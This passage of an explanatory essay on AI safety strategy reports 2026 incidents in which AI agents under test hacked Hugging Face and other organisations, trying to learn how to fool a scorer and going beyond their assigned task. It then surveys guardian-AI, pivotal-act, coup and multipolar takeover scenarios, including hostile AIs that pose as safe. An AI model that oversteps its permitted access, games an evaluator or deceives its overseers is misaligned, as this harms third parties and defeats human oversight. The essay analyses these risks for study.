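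This was an internal failure for OpenAI and an external threat to Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Hugging Face had no say in the tests, the safeguards or the decision to continue after the June alert. During the attack it could protect its own systems but could not shut down the agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time but did not know what they were doing. By the time the two companies shared what they knew, the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face's defences may not be the only reason it ended, since many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons the METR and Redwood investigators could not explain.

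The accounts differ on the motive. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's first statement (2026) gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their account is probably better, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive mostly from actions. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the tests required, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They therefore attacked another company without improving their scores. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

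The independent investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described the agents as often unreliable. They accepted no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. They also admitted that some of their editorial decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

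Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese model would have caused an international crisis. Victims have reason to want such a law to apply, because the developer decides how carefully to run the tests while other people suffer much of the damage.

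### Other incidents in 2026

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also reached real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Software that one of the models had published ran on 15 outside systems. By October, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases, and OpenAI had apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian government website. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

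Most victims are likely to be worse than Hugging Face at noticing an attack. CERT-In reported that AI models under test had also broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of those organisations noticed, and they learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies chose to disclose them. An organisation attacked by a less open developer's agent might therefore never find out.

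We can't calculate a rate from the known cases because nobody has published how many such tests companies run. One study by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a rough indication. Cross reports that agents in the study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. If other tests each carried the same risk, independently of one another, a developer that ran 20 of them would have about an 82 per cent chance of at least one such incident.

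## Using the first powerful AI to prevent dangerous ones

Hugging Face could do little about OpenAI's agents until they attacked. A project with a far stronger AI than anyone else's might stop dangerous AIs while other people are still building them. That is the purpose of first-mover advantage, the last of the five requirements in the 2011 list.

### The first-mover argument

The argument has four premises:

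1. One project has a lead, meaning that it reaches some critical level of ability before the next most capable project.
2. Its AI gains ability so fast from there that it becomes overwhelmingly superior before anyone catches up.
3. The AI is itself safe.
4. Its superiority includes a practical way to stop other people's dangerous AIs.

If all four are true, one project's success protects everybody. If only the third is false, the plan is worse than useless, because it gives overwhelming power to an unsafe AI.

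Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, described a first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold. An Unfriendly mind in that position can wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one can prevent hostile AIs from arising or from doing harm.

He gave three examples of such a threshold. In the first, an AI that can improve itself reaches superintelligence within weeks, and there are too few other projects for any of them to develop a self-improving AI before then. In the second, two AIs are almost level. One works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and achieves molecular nanotechnology (building machines precisely from atoms and molecules) six hours before it, which is long enough to disable the rival's research. In the third, the first AI to absorb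 the internet keeps other AIs out of it and holds back their developers by economic domination, blackmail or persuasion.

The second example now looks less likely. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately in 2020, but nobody used it to develop nanotechnology. Being the first to solve a hard scientific problem may bring little power if many slower steps remain before the solution can be used.

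In a 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bayesian Investor found some of the claims about speed in Yudkowsky's chapter implausible, but thought his argument survived. It requires only that moving first matters a great deal, which the reviewer thought depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. This is true if the leader is years ahead, but a project that is only weeks ahead needs very rapid gains, or its rivals will catch up before it can do anything about them.

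Yudkowsky also pointed to *Homo sapiens*, a close genetic relative of the chimpanzee that developed speech and abstract thought slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. But unlike chimpanzees, a rival AI company can read the leader's research, hire its engineers or steal its designs.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that a lead is not enough without the fourth premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. It had no way of using its lead for this purpose that its leaders were willing to accept.

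In *Imposing FAI*, a forum discussion of how anyone could make every AI Friendly, several people gave the first-mover argument as the standard answer. One of them was not satisfied with it, calling it "an awfully detailed prediction" to make without a technical theory of general AI. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to confident predictions that no AI will ever gain such an advantage.

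### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky divided strategies against global risks by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one small group can defeat it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place. He thought a local effort could speed up a technology, but that slowing one down usually takes a majority and halting one usually takes everyone.

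Whether a strategy needs the cooperation of most people or of everyone depends on what AIs can do. A majority is enough if the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and many Friendly AIs can protect people from a few Unfriendly ones. Researchers could then copy one another's successes, and the law could require them to report their safety methods. Everyone must cooperate if one AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of all the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more. Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in that case. He stressed that people cannot choose which of these situations they face.

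He described two local strategies. The easy one works if human institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from Unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people can take back. The difficult one applies when there is a first-mover effect, and it requires somebody to get Friendly AI right at the first attempt, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky chose to work on the difficult strategy, the one designed for a decisive first AI, for three reasons. Political movements take decades and usually fail, and raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics. He also thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. Finally, he argued that wrongly planning for slow improvement is worse than wrongly planning for a jump. A strategy designed for slowly improving AIs fails catastrophically if the first AI decides everything. If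 no jump occurs, the work done to prepare for one is still useful for safety, and its supporters can switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly.

The first reason has weakened, since a hundred million dollars would no longer put a project among the leaders. The third reason justifies safety research but not trying to be first. A project that tries to lead has to improve its AI's abilities as well as its safety, which gives rivals a reason to hurry. If no jump occurs, the project may have lost the trust that a majoritarian strategy needs.

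Yudkowsky later put more weight on politics. By 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was calling for international agreements and a total halt to AI development. In 2008 he had said that measures of this kind tend to require impossible unanimity.

### Proposals for a guardian

The proposals for using a first AI in this way have different names, and they ask for very different machines.

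| Proposal | What the AI has to do | For how long | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Control matter throughout the Solar System and block attacks and coercion | Indefinitely | Nobody; it acts on its own understanding of Friendliness |
| Singleton | Defeat any threat to a single supreme authority | As long as the authority lasts | Whoever holds the authority, which may be the AI |
| AI Nanny | Watch the world and stop dangerous technology without greatly improving itself | Until people know how to build a safe superintelligence | Its builders, through the goals they give it |
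| Proactive AI | Prevent other people from creating AIs that could improve very rapidly | As long as anyone could create one | People or the AI itself |
| Reactive AI | Limit such AIs, or make them safe, once they appear | As long as they could appear | People or the AI itself |
| Pivotal act | Carry out one drastic action | Briefly, but the effect has to last | The project's staff |

The Sysop, short for "system operator", is the most ambitious. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that the first superhuman Friendly AI would probably become a single operating system for the Solar System. It would first develop nanotechnology by the quickest route, then spread tiny machines across the planet. It would offer everyone a choice between staying on Earth and moving their mind into a computer, with an equal share of the Solar System. People could live much as they liked, but any attempt to harm somebody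 else would fail. In his example, a man can do anything with the matter he controls, but he gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting a Sysop. First, if new AIs keep arriving, an aggressive one will appear sooner or later. Second, if defence proves stronger than attack, a cruel ruler could torture countless victims behind perfect defences, and nobody could reach them. A Sysop would prevent both. Because of the second danger, even perfect defences would not solve the whole problem.

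He wanted the AI, not the programmers, to decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its values and on facts that may not all be known yet. If it found that no single agent can be trusted with so much power, it would favour many independent civilisations instead. This leaves an enormous political decision to the AI's judgement, so the outcome depends on whether the AI is really Friendly.

Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea. His 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A Sysop would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government, a worldwide dictatorship or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. The first AI could create one if it gave its owner what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough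 superiority to dominate all rivals. A singleton could end races between AI projects, but it could also make a bad government permanent, since it could prevent any threat to its rule.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest guardian. His AI Nanny would keep things under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. Turchin and colleagues list its four properties:

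- general intelligence somewhat above the human level;
- connection to powerful worldwide surveillance systems;
- control of a massive contingent of robots;
- a cognitive architecture with an explicit set of goals.

Goertzel wanted the AI's goals to include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly increasing its own intelligence. He also wanted it to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

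Turchin and colleagues describe four versions of the Nanny. The first is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The second draws on a vast store of knowledge and could direct such a network. The third is a network of narrow AIs that police other AIs, and the fourth is a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above apes. They doubt that even the more modest versions can appear without a world government, because the Nanny's design does not include a way for it to gain control of the world.

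Dewey distinguishes proactive from reactive guardian AIs by when they act. As Turchin and colleagues explain it, a proactive AI prevents the creation of other AIs, by pre-emptive war if necessary, while a reactive AI only limits the rapid takeoffs of others or ensures that they are safe. A reactive AI leaves people far more freedom, but it has to stop every dangerous AI. If a new AI can become dangerous within hours, the guardian has to detect and contain it in that time. Dewey thought an AI that did not improve itself might be able to do either job.

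A pivotal act is a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that lastingly removes the danger from other AIs. Yudkowsky's standard example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), was to have an AI build tiny machines that melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. He gave it as a rough indication of how much power such an act would require, not as a proposal. The effect would also be hard to make last, because chip factories could replace the processors. Somebody would have to destroy or monitor the factories, or use the delay to solve the problem in another way.

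The length of the task matters because a guardian can fail in any year. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, its chance of failing each year could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. The pivotal act avoids this requirement for the AI because people can switch it off afterwards, but they then have to maintain the result.

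### Whether a limited guardian is easier to make safe

An AI Nanny or a pivotal act is appealing because it seems to need less internal safety than a Sysop. The builders only have to stop other people from building dangerous AI, without deciding what the best possible future is.

According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The Nanny has to keep its goals for a long time and accept correction from people while it controls surveillance systems and robots. It also has to distinguish dangerous laboratories from harmless ones and determine how much force is acceptable against each. If it is instructed to minimize the number of dangerous AIs, it could do so by imprisoning every programmer.

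Turchin and colleagues suggest that the builders could limit the danger by making the Nanny large, slow to change and dependent on stored knowledge. An enormous program could not easily escape onto the internet, and one made of many opaque neural networks would be hard to improve. But that opacity would also make it hard for people to check its goals.

The Nanny has to be weak enough for people to control but strong enough to control everyone else. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs that refuse to increase their abilities beyond a fixed point make no difference if they can neither defeat unlimited AIs nor prevent them from arising. A level of ability that meets both requirements may exist today, while the AIs the Nanny would have to stop are fairly weak, but it may disappear as rivals' AIs keep improving. A Nanny with fixed abilities therefore has to stop their progress early or become obsolete.

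A pivotal act requires less because it is short and the AI's builders can specify it narrowly. They could give the AI only the knowledge it needs and inspect the plan before carrying it out. This is probably the best answer to Muehlhauser and Salamon, but only a partial one. Any AI able to disable the world's advanced computing could do immense harm with the same abilities, and people cannot rehearse the act at full scale.

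A guardian's builders also have to know that it is safe before they give it power, even while they fear somebody else's AI. A participant in *Imposing FAI* suggested that any Unfriendly AI could exploit this fear. It would first convince people that it was Friendly, then that an Unfriendly AI elsewhere was almost ready. It might not need the first step if it could pass for the less dangerous of the two. A project can reduce this risk by not relying on its AI's claims about rivals, and by deciding in advance what evidence would justify releasing it.

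### Provoking the people it is meant to stop

Other countries may try to stop the guardian before it works. Turchin and colleagues observe that if an AI built in the United States prevents China from building one, international law could treat this as an act of war. They think a country that expects this might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They compare the plan to the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary Doomsday bomb, which could be more provocative to build than an attack would be. Countries could also threaten sabotage short of war.

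Some invented figures show how the decision depends on what the losers can expect. Suppose a rival state values the present balance of power at 10, life under the guardian at 2 and the result of a pre-emptive strike at 4. If it thinks the plan will succeed with probability *q*, leaving the project alone is worth

10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*.

The rival has a reason to strike once *q* is above 75 per cent. An announcement by a project with a strong AI could raise *q* past that point. If the project could credibly promise the rival terms worth 6, leaving the project alone would always be worth at least 6 to the rival, and it would have no reason to strike.

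Such a promise is hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it once the guardian was in control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after general AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Rivals would probably also want to inspect the guardian's goals, which would require the project to show them its most valuable work.

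A project could keep its plan secret instead. But rivals who know it has a very strong AI may suspect such a plan anyway. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking the guardian. Turchin and colleagues add that if a theory of AI safety depends on the first AI taking over the world, its supporters may be unable to publish it, because authorities could classify such an AI as a weapon.

They also consider gentler routes. The first AI might gain influence through commercial success or by offering to mediate disputes for anyone. Countries could also build a guardian together through a project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. These routes are less likely to start a war, but they take time. A joint project also needs broad political agreement, which the local strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

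### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a project does harm by planning such an act, long before it has an AI that could perform one. If outsiders learn that a laboratory means to shut down everyone else's AI by force, they can reasonably see it as a threat, and they have less reason to share safety information with it or to agree on limits. Inside the laboratory, staff have to trust their colleagues with power over the rest of the world, and may fight over whether and when to use it.

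Critch also found a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. Even if somebody has to stop dangerous uses of AI, it does not follow that one laboratory must do it alone and by force. The laboratory could use its AI to produce convincing evidence of the danger to show governments and the public, who would have more right to act.

Defenders of the pivotal act reply that even with good evidence, governments may act too late or not at all. They point to the slow and incomplete restrictions on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time there is, because evidence can persuade governments over several years but hardly over a few weeks. Critch's point about trust still applies if time is short, because a laboratory that has frightened everyone will find it harder to persuade them in an emergency.

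There is another reason to be wary of acting alone, known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten projects could each perform a drastic act that would in fact do more harm than good. Each judges the act separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Even if all the projects are careful and well-meaning, the act is likely to happen because the most mistaken of them decides for everyone. If a majority of the ten had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of the act would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

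### Power over the guardian

Suppose the guardian works, stays under human control and starts no war. The people who direct it then have power that nobody can check.

*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a forum post, argues that good intentions beforehand offer little protection against the abuse of a powerful AI. Evolution may have given people tendencies that appear only when they can exploit others without punishment. Most people have never been in that position, so they can sincerely but wrongly believe they would not abuse power. They might use the AI for themselves and their families while persuading themselves that they were helping humanity. The writer thought a rich company or a defence department was more likely than Yudkowsky's institute to control the first powerful AI, but objected to giving any small group unlimited power before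 somebody had worked out how to do it safely.

In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that the builders fix the AI's goals before it becomes powerful, while they still have the same reasons as ordinary people to behave well. Another reader had pointed out that some countries have few corrupt politicians. The writer replied that those politicians work under rules that reward better behaviour, whereas no rules would bind the owners of a guardian AI unless somebody built them in beforehand.

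Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why AI could make such abuse easier than before. A dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. They identify three dangers:

- leaders make a workforce of AIs loyal to themselves instead of to the law;
- somebody builds secret loyalties into AIs that other people trust;
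- a few people gain exclusive access to abilities useful for a coup, such as planning military strategy or breaking into computers.

The third is hard to separate from the first-mover plan, which depends on one project having abilities that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, have others check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several independent bodies. A guardian project could follow all this advice and still keep its lead over outsiders. For example, it could require approval from a court, a legislature and an international body before the guardian used force. Each approval makes abuse harder but slows the guardian's response, a serious drawback if it has to stop an AI within hours.

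Yudkowsky proposed instead that no human direct the AI. He thought people fear concentrated power because evolution has given humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a machine need not have that tendency. He therefore saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not acquire as much power as it could. This removes the danger from corrupt owners after the AI takes control, though not the danger from the people who program it. It also gives up the protection of human control if the AI's goals are wrong. A project cannot fully protect against both misuse and wrong goals, because anyone with the power to correct the AI also has some power to misuse it.

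### How long leads last

The first premise holds only if one project is well ahead of the rest. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another in public indexes that combine the results of many tests into one score, which suggests that a project should not count on a lead of several years.

A hypothetical seven-week lead would be enough in Yudkowsky's examples, where an AI gains overwhelming power in hours or weeks, but far too short if the same gains took years. With a lead this short, the argument depends heavily on its second premise, that gains are rapid.

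Such a lead also leaves little time for precautions. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would use up more than a fifth of a seven-week lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay to the training of new models would use up almost all of it. Yudkowsky foresaw this difficulty in 2001. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that was improving very fast would slow down until its programmers had caught up. For instance, an AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself after 50,000 that nobody had checked. But he wanted the delay to be short compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, so that a careless rival could not overtake. By that standard, a project with a seven-week lead could take a few days for checking.

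A public index can misstate a company's real lead because it ranks only models that outsiders can test. Companies also run models that they never release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Testing times can distort the ranking too. Suppose company A tests a finished model for 20 weeks before releasing it. Company B finishes an equally good model eight weeks after A but tests it for only four weeks. B's model comes out in week 12 and A's in week 20, so B appears to be eight weeks ahead when it is actually eight weeks behind.

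An index can also exaggerate a lead. A company may reach first place by a tiny margin, or release a model early because a rival is about to overtake it. A high average over many tests is weak evidence of the particular abilities a guardian would need, such as finding and disabling hidden projects, and a company in third place overall could be first in those.

Faster research by AI would change what a short lead is worth. Suppose the leader has a lead of *L* weeks when its AI becomes good enough to make research *k* times as fast. The rival reaches the same point *L* weeks later and then also works *k* times as fast. The rival remains *L* weeks behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability grows to

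*k* × *L*

weeks of progress at the old speed. With a seven-week lead and research ten times as fast, the leader would be 70 weeks of ordinary progress ahead, or about 16 months. If the speed of research kept rising as the AI improved, the gap would grow further. An index of released models would also become a much poorer guide, because a model released seven weeks earlier would already be 70 weeks of ordinary progress out of date.

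Precautions would also sacrifice more progress. If the leader stopped for six of its seven weeks while the rival continued, its advantage would fall from 70 weeks of ordinary progress to ten. The leader would therefore have the strongest reason to skip checks when its AI was changing fastest.

Nobody has shown that AI will speed up research this much. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research and development does not measure how much faster the work goes, and experiments that need scarce computing power may slow even a very capable AI researcher. The public record gives little support to a plan that needs a long lead, so its best chance is a sharp acceleration that begins inside one company and stays there. If a rival steals the model on the first day, the company has no lead, however fast its research goes.

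## Many AIs that keep one another in check

If the leading project is only weeks or months ahead, several projects may reach powerful AI at about the same time, and none will be able to stop the rest. People would then have to rely on most AIs being safe and together containing the few that are not. Human societies work in much the same way. A city can function with some dishonest residents because a lone criminal is weaker than everyone else combined.

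### Nets of AIs

Turchin and colleagues call this arrangement a net of AIs. Together, the AIs in the net are far more intelligent than any single rogue AI (one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to control it), so they can police it, much as an immune system stops a single cell from multiplying without limit. They also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goal doesn't determine everybody's future, but some of those goals will probably be bad for people.

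A stable net would jointly hold the supreme power that a singleton has, so Turchin and colleagues call it a "multipolar singleton". They list what it needs:

- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- The AIs benefit from cooperation and have a peaceful way to settle disputes.
- Their final goals differ, and some are better for people than others.
- They have room to pursue ambitious goals without fighting, for example by expanding into space in different directions.
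- They all gain from a police force that stops any AI from improving itself without limit.

The number of AIs affects how the net behaves. Two would face each other as the superpowers did in the Cold War, while dozens might behave like states and billions like people. Among dozens of AIs, a majority can outvote and overpower a rogue one, but if there are only two and one goes wrong, there is no majority to stop it. Slow progress makes a large number of AIs more likely, because more projects have time to build one.

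Turchin and colleagues suggest that projects could create a net of AIs by sharing their ideas, data and results. Nobody inside the group would get far ahead, and outsiders would lack the benefits of membership. The group would also notice if a project stopped publishing. When German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, their silence hinted at work on a bomb. Bostrom objected that openness could speed up dangerous research, and a rogue project could use everyone's results while publishing none of its own. The leading companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so this kind of openness looks unlikely. Forethought more modestly proposes spreading power by distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

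In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the most ambitious case for decentralisation. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, one that combines human and machine intelligence, is far more intelligent than any individual, and has no single goal. People mostly deal with one another voluntarily, so changes tend to benefit those involved. Companies and states are also superhuman in some respects, and civilisation has survived competition among many of them. New AIs could join civilisation as further participants, working for many different owners.

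In reply to the first-mover argument, they also say that designers who can control the first powerful AI well enough to give it the right goal should be able to stop it from taking over and let many parties deploy AIs like it. Nobody would then have to settle what humanity really wants, a question that attempts to specify a perfect goal failed to answer.

Companies and states depend on people, who can resign, refuse orders or report crimes, but a company made up of AIs does not need people. Peterson and colleagues recognise a related problem, that human skills may have little economic value once AIs surpass them. They suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. People could then live as owners instead of workers, as long as the AIs respected their property.

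The balance also depends on secure computers, since an AI that can break into the machines that enforce the rules can ignore the rules. Peterson and colleagues say most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle to using them is a multi-trillion-dollar software industry built on insecure foundations. Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which is a problem for their proposal because a balance takes time to form.

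### Services instead of one mind

A project might also get checks and balances from how it organises its own AIs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform tasks, including developing new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and AI could keep improving without any single system rewriting itself.

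In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler explains how multiple AIs could handle a large project. Several models compete to propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan with advice from other AIs, specialised agents carry it out, and separate systems monitor budgets and legal compliance. A harmful proposal then has to get past critics looking for its faults. People could therefore use AIs they don't fully trust, provided the AIs don't conspire.

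Drexler acknowledges that these services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. Competition may also undermine the arrangement. Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's argument that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act as an agent, so a market in tools may turn into a market in agents. Developers already sell agents widely.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

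A majority of safe AIs is useful only while it remains a majority. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a condition under which it would. The condition is that whatever strategy an unsafe AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can "steal" (copy) it by using an equivalent one, and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means power and resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, knowledge and computers.

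Suppose safe AIs hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and hostile ones hold 1 per cent. The safe side then amounts to 99 groups, each with as many resources as the hostile one. If every group can copy the hostile group's best strategy, no group has an advantage, and each should end up with 1 per cent of the influence on average, which leaves the safe side with 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had made this argument for games in which the players compete for a fixed total.

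It depends on four conditions:

1. Safe AIs are about as capable as hostile ones, so making an AI safe costs little.
2. The same resources are useful whatever goal their owner has.
3. One side's loss is the other's gain, so nobody profits from pure destruction.
4. People who control safe AIs actually use them to keep up.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption can fail. The main ones are:

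- Developers may find it easier to build AIs, and institutions, for goals that are easy to check.
- Humans have to stay alive to decide what they want, while some hostile AIs don't need any humans.
- People have to stay in touch with the world, which exposes them to manipulation, and some positions may be easier to argue for than others.
- A hostile AI can threaten to destroy things that its rivals value.
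- A reckless group can take risks that endanger everyone but pay off mainly for itself.
- AIs with simple goals may find it easier to unite.
- People want good lives now as well as influence later.

The first of these already affects ordinary business. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes the worry that AI services will be naturally better at increasing clicks or profits than at giving a website's users real value. Clicks and profits are easy to measure, so AI could strengthen the groups with the most measurable aims even if nobody builds a hostile AI.

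### How fast a small minority can catch up

Unequal growth can defeat a very large majority. Suppose nobody fights, and the safe AIs double their resources every 12 months. If the hostile AIs grow at the same rate, they will still have 1 per cent after a century. If they double every *d* months, with *d* below 12, they reach parity after

*t* = log₂(99) / (12/*d* − 1) years.

The numerator, about 6.63, is how many doublings behind they start. The denominator is how many more doublings they complete each year than the safe side does.

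| Hostile AIs double every | Parity if they start with 1% | Parity if they start with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 73 years | 110 years |
| 9 months | 20 years | 30 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |

Cutting the hostile AIs' initial share by a factor of ten delays parity by ten years if they double every nine months, but by only a little more than three years if they double every six months. A safe majority should therefore worry more about a hostile minority's growth rate than about its size. The majority also doesn't have to wait for parity to act, since it starts with 99 times the minority's resources and could use them to stop it. A hostile AI that understands this has good reason to pretend to be safe while it grows.

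Christiano accepts that hostile AIs may care more about the long term than people do, but he thinks this may give them only a one-time advantage. If the safe side spends a tenth of its resources on other things once, it still has about 98.9 per cent of the total. If it has to do so every year, and both sides' resources otherwise double annually, the hostile side catches up in about 44 years. Keeping people alive takes resources every year, but a shrinking share of the total if resources double annually and the population doesn't.

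In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, pointed out a conflict between copying strategies and corrigibility. A corrigible AI defers to its user even when the user is mistaken, so if a hostile AI's strategy is too subtle for the user to understand, the user may prevent the safe AI from copying it. Christiano replied that the user could give a much broader instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep it under the user's control. Dai answered that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI is safe and broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

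Christiano said his scheme had always been about what the user would want on reflection. But the conflict remains in practice, because a user who checks every step will fall behind, and one who gives the AI broad authority relies more on its goals being right. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### What a friendly AI has to protect

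A friendly AI is at a greater disadvantage in a fight. It has to protect people's food, water and air, while its opponent may need only computers and electricity. It should obey the law and wait for permission where required. It also has to refuse some effective weapons, such as an engineered virus that would kill the people it is defending. A friendly side with 99 times the resources could probably win despite these restrictions, but they might cause it to lose to an equal opponent.

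A hostile AI can also use blackmail. Suppose it threatens to kill a large number of people, and a friendly AI considers this outcome as bad as losing 1,000 units of resources. If the friendly AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the threat is real, avoiding it is worth up to

0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units.

If a friendly AI gives in to a hostile AI's threat to harm people, it invites more threats. It can't make the same threat in return, because the hostile AI doesn't care about people. It could commit itself never to give in, but this protects people only if the hostile AI learns of the commitment and believes it before making an irrevocable threat.

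Intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent such conflicts, even though a settlement would usually leave both sides better off than a war. Each side may overestimate its chances because the other hides its strength, or the two may not trust each other to keep a bargain. AIs might overcome both problems by inspecting one another's code or making commitments they cannot break. But inspecting a very complex AI may take too much computation, and an AI under pressure early in a race may not want to reveal how it works. Some AIs may also want conflict for its own sake, for example out of spite. Others may fail to agree on which of several settlements to choose.

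Good goals are not enough to keep a friendly AI out of a disastrous war. It could commit itself too early in bargaining or misunderstand what its owners would consider worth fighting for. Peterson and colleagues describe a similar danger in plans for a shared defence against nanotechnology. If one side might deploy the system first, the others have reason to strike before it does, even if nobody wants a war. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this problem.

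*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. A related proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal by making it care slightly more about some worthless object than about the people a blackmailer might threaten. The blackmailer would then have reason to threaten the object instead, and nobody would die if the bargaining failed. The designers would have to make sure the AI never sacrificed people for the object in any other situation, and the blackmailer would have to believe the goal was real.

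### Almost friendly AIs

An AI that is nearly friendly may be worse for people than one that ignores them. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the race model, compares the two in *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*. An indifferent AI might aim to turn everything into paper clips. A false-friendly AI has a bad version of a human value. For example, an AI told to keep people safe might put everyone in a bunker, lobotomised and on a drip.

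Suppose one friendly AI has to bargain with many indifferent ones. The indifferent AIs might take most of the universe and leave the friendly AI a single galaxy, where people could live very good lives. They would give up only that galaxy's resources. A false-friendly AI would object to the good lives themselves, because people who live freely take risks. It might accept only a compromise in which people are half-lobotomised.

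The friendly AI might agree to this, because a goal that works well when the AI acts alone can work badly when it has to bargain. Armstrong's example is an AI that tries to keep both human happiness and the satisfaction of human preferences high, with most weight on whichever is lower. Alone, it would provide plenty of both. If it had to bargain with an AI that favors happiness but opposes satisfying preferences, it might settle for great happiness and little preference satisfaction.

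This weakens one argument for a net, that diverse goals protect people against a mistake in any one of them. One commenter hoped that AIs with partial goals, such as one that valued safety and another that valued fun, might together produce a tolerable world. But several partial versions of human values need not add up to a good one. A reply imagined the AIs agreeing on the bunker while running a tiny part of each brain to make repeated choices that technically counted as freedom.

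Designers usually create a false-friendly AI by trying and failing to build a friendly one, and Armstrong thinks the failure could be more dangerous the closer they come to succeeding. He advises them to make sure that, if they fail, a truly friendly AI could safely compromise with the one they built.

### When one attacker is enough

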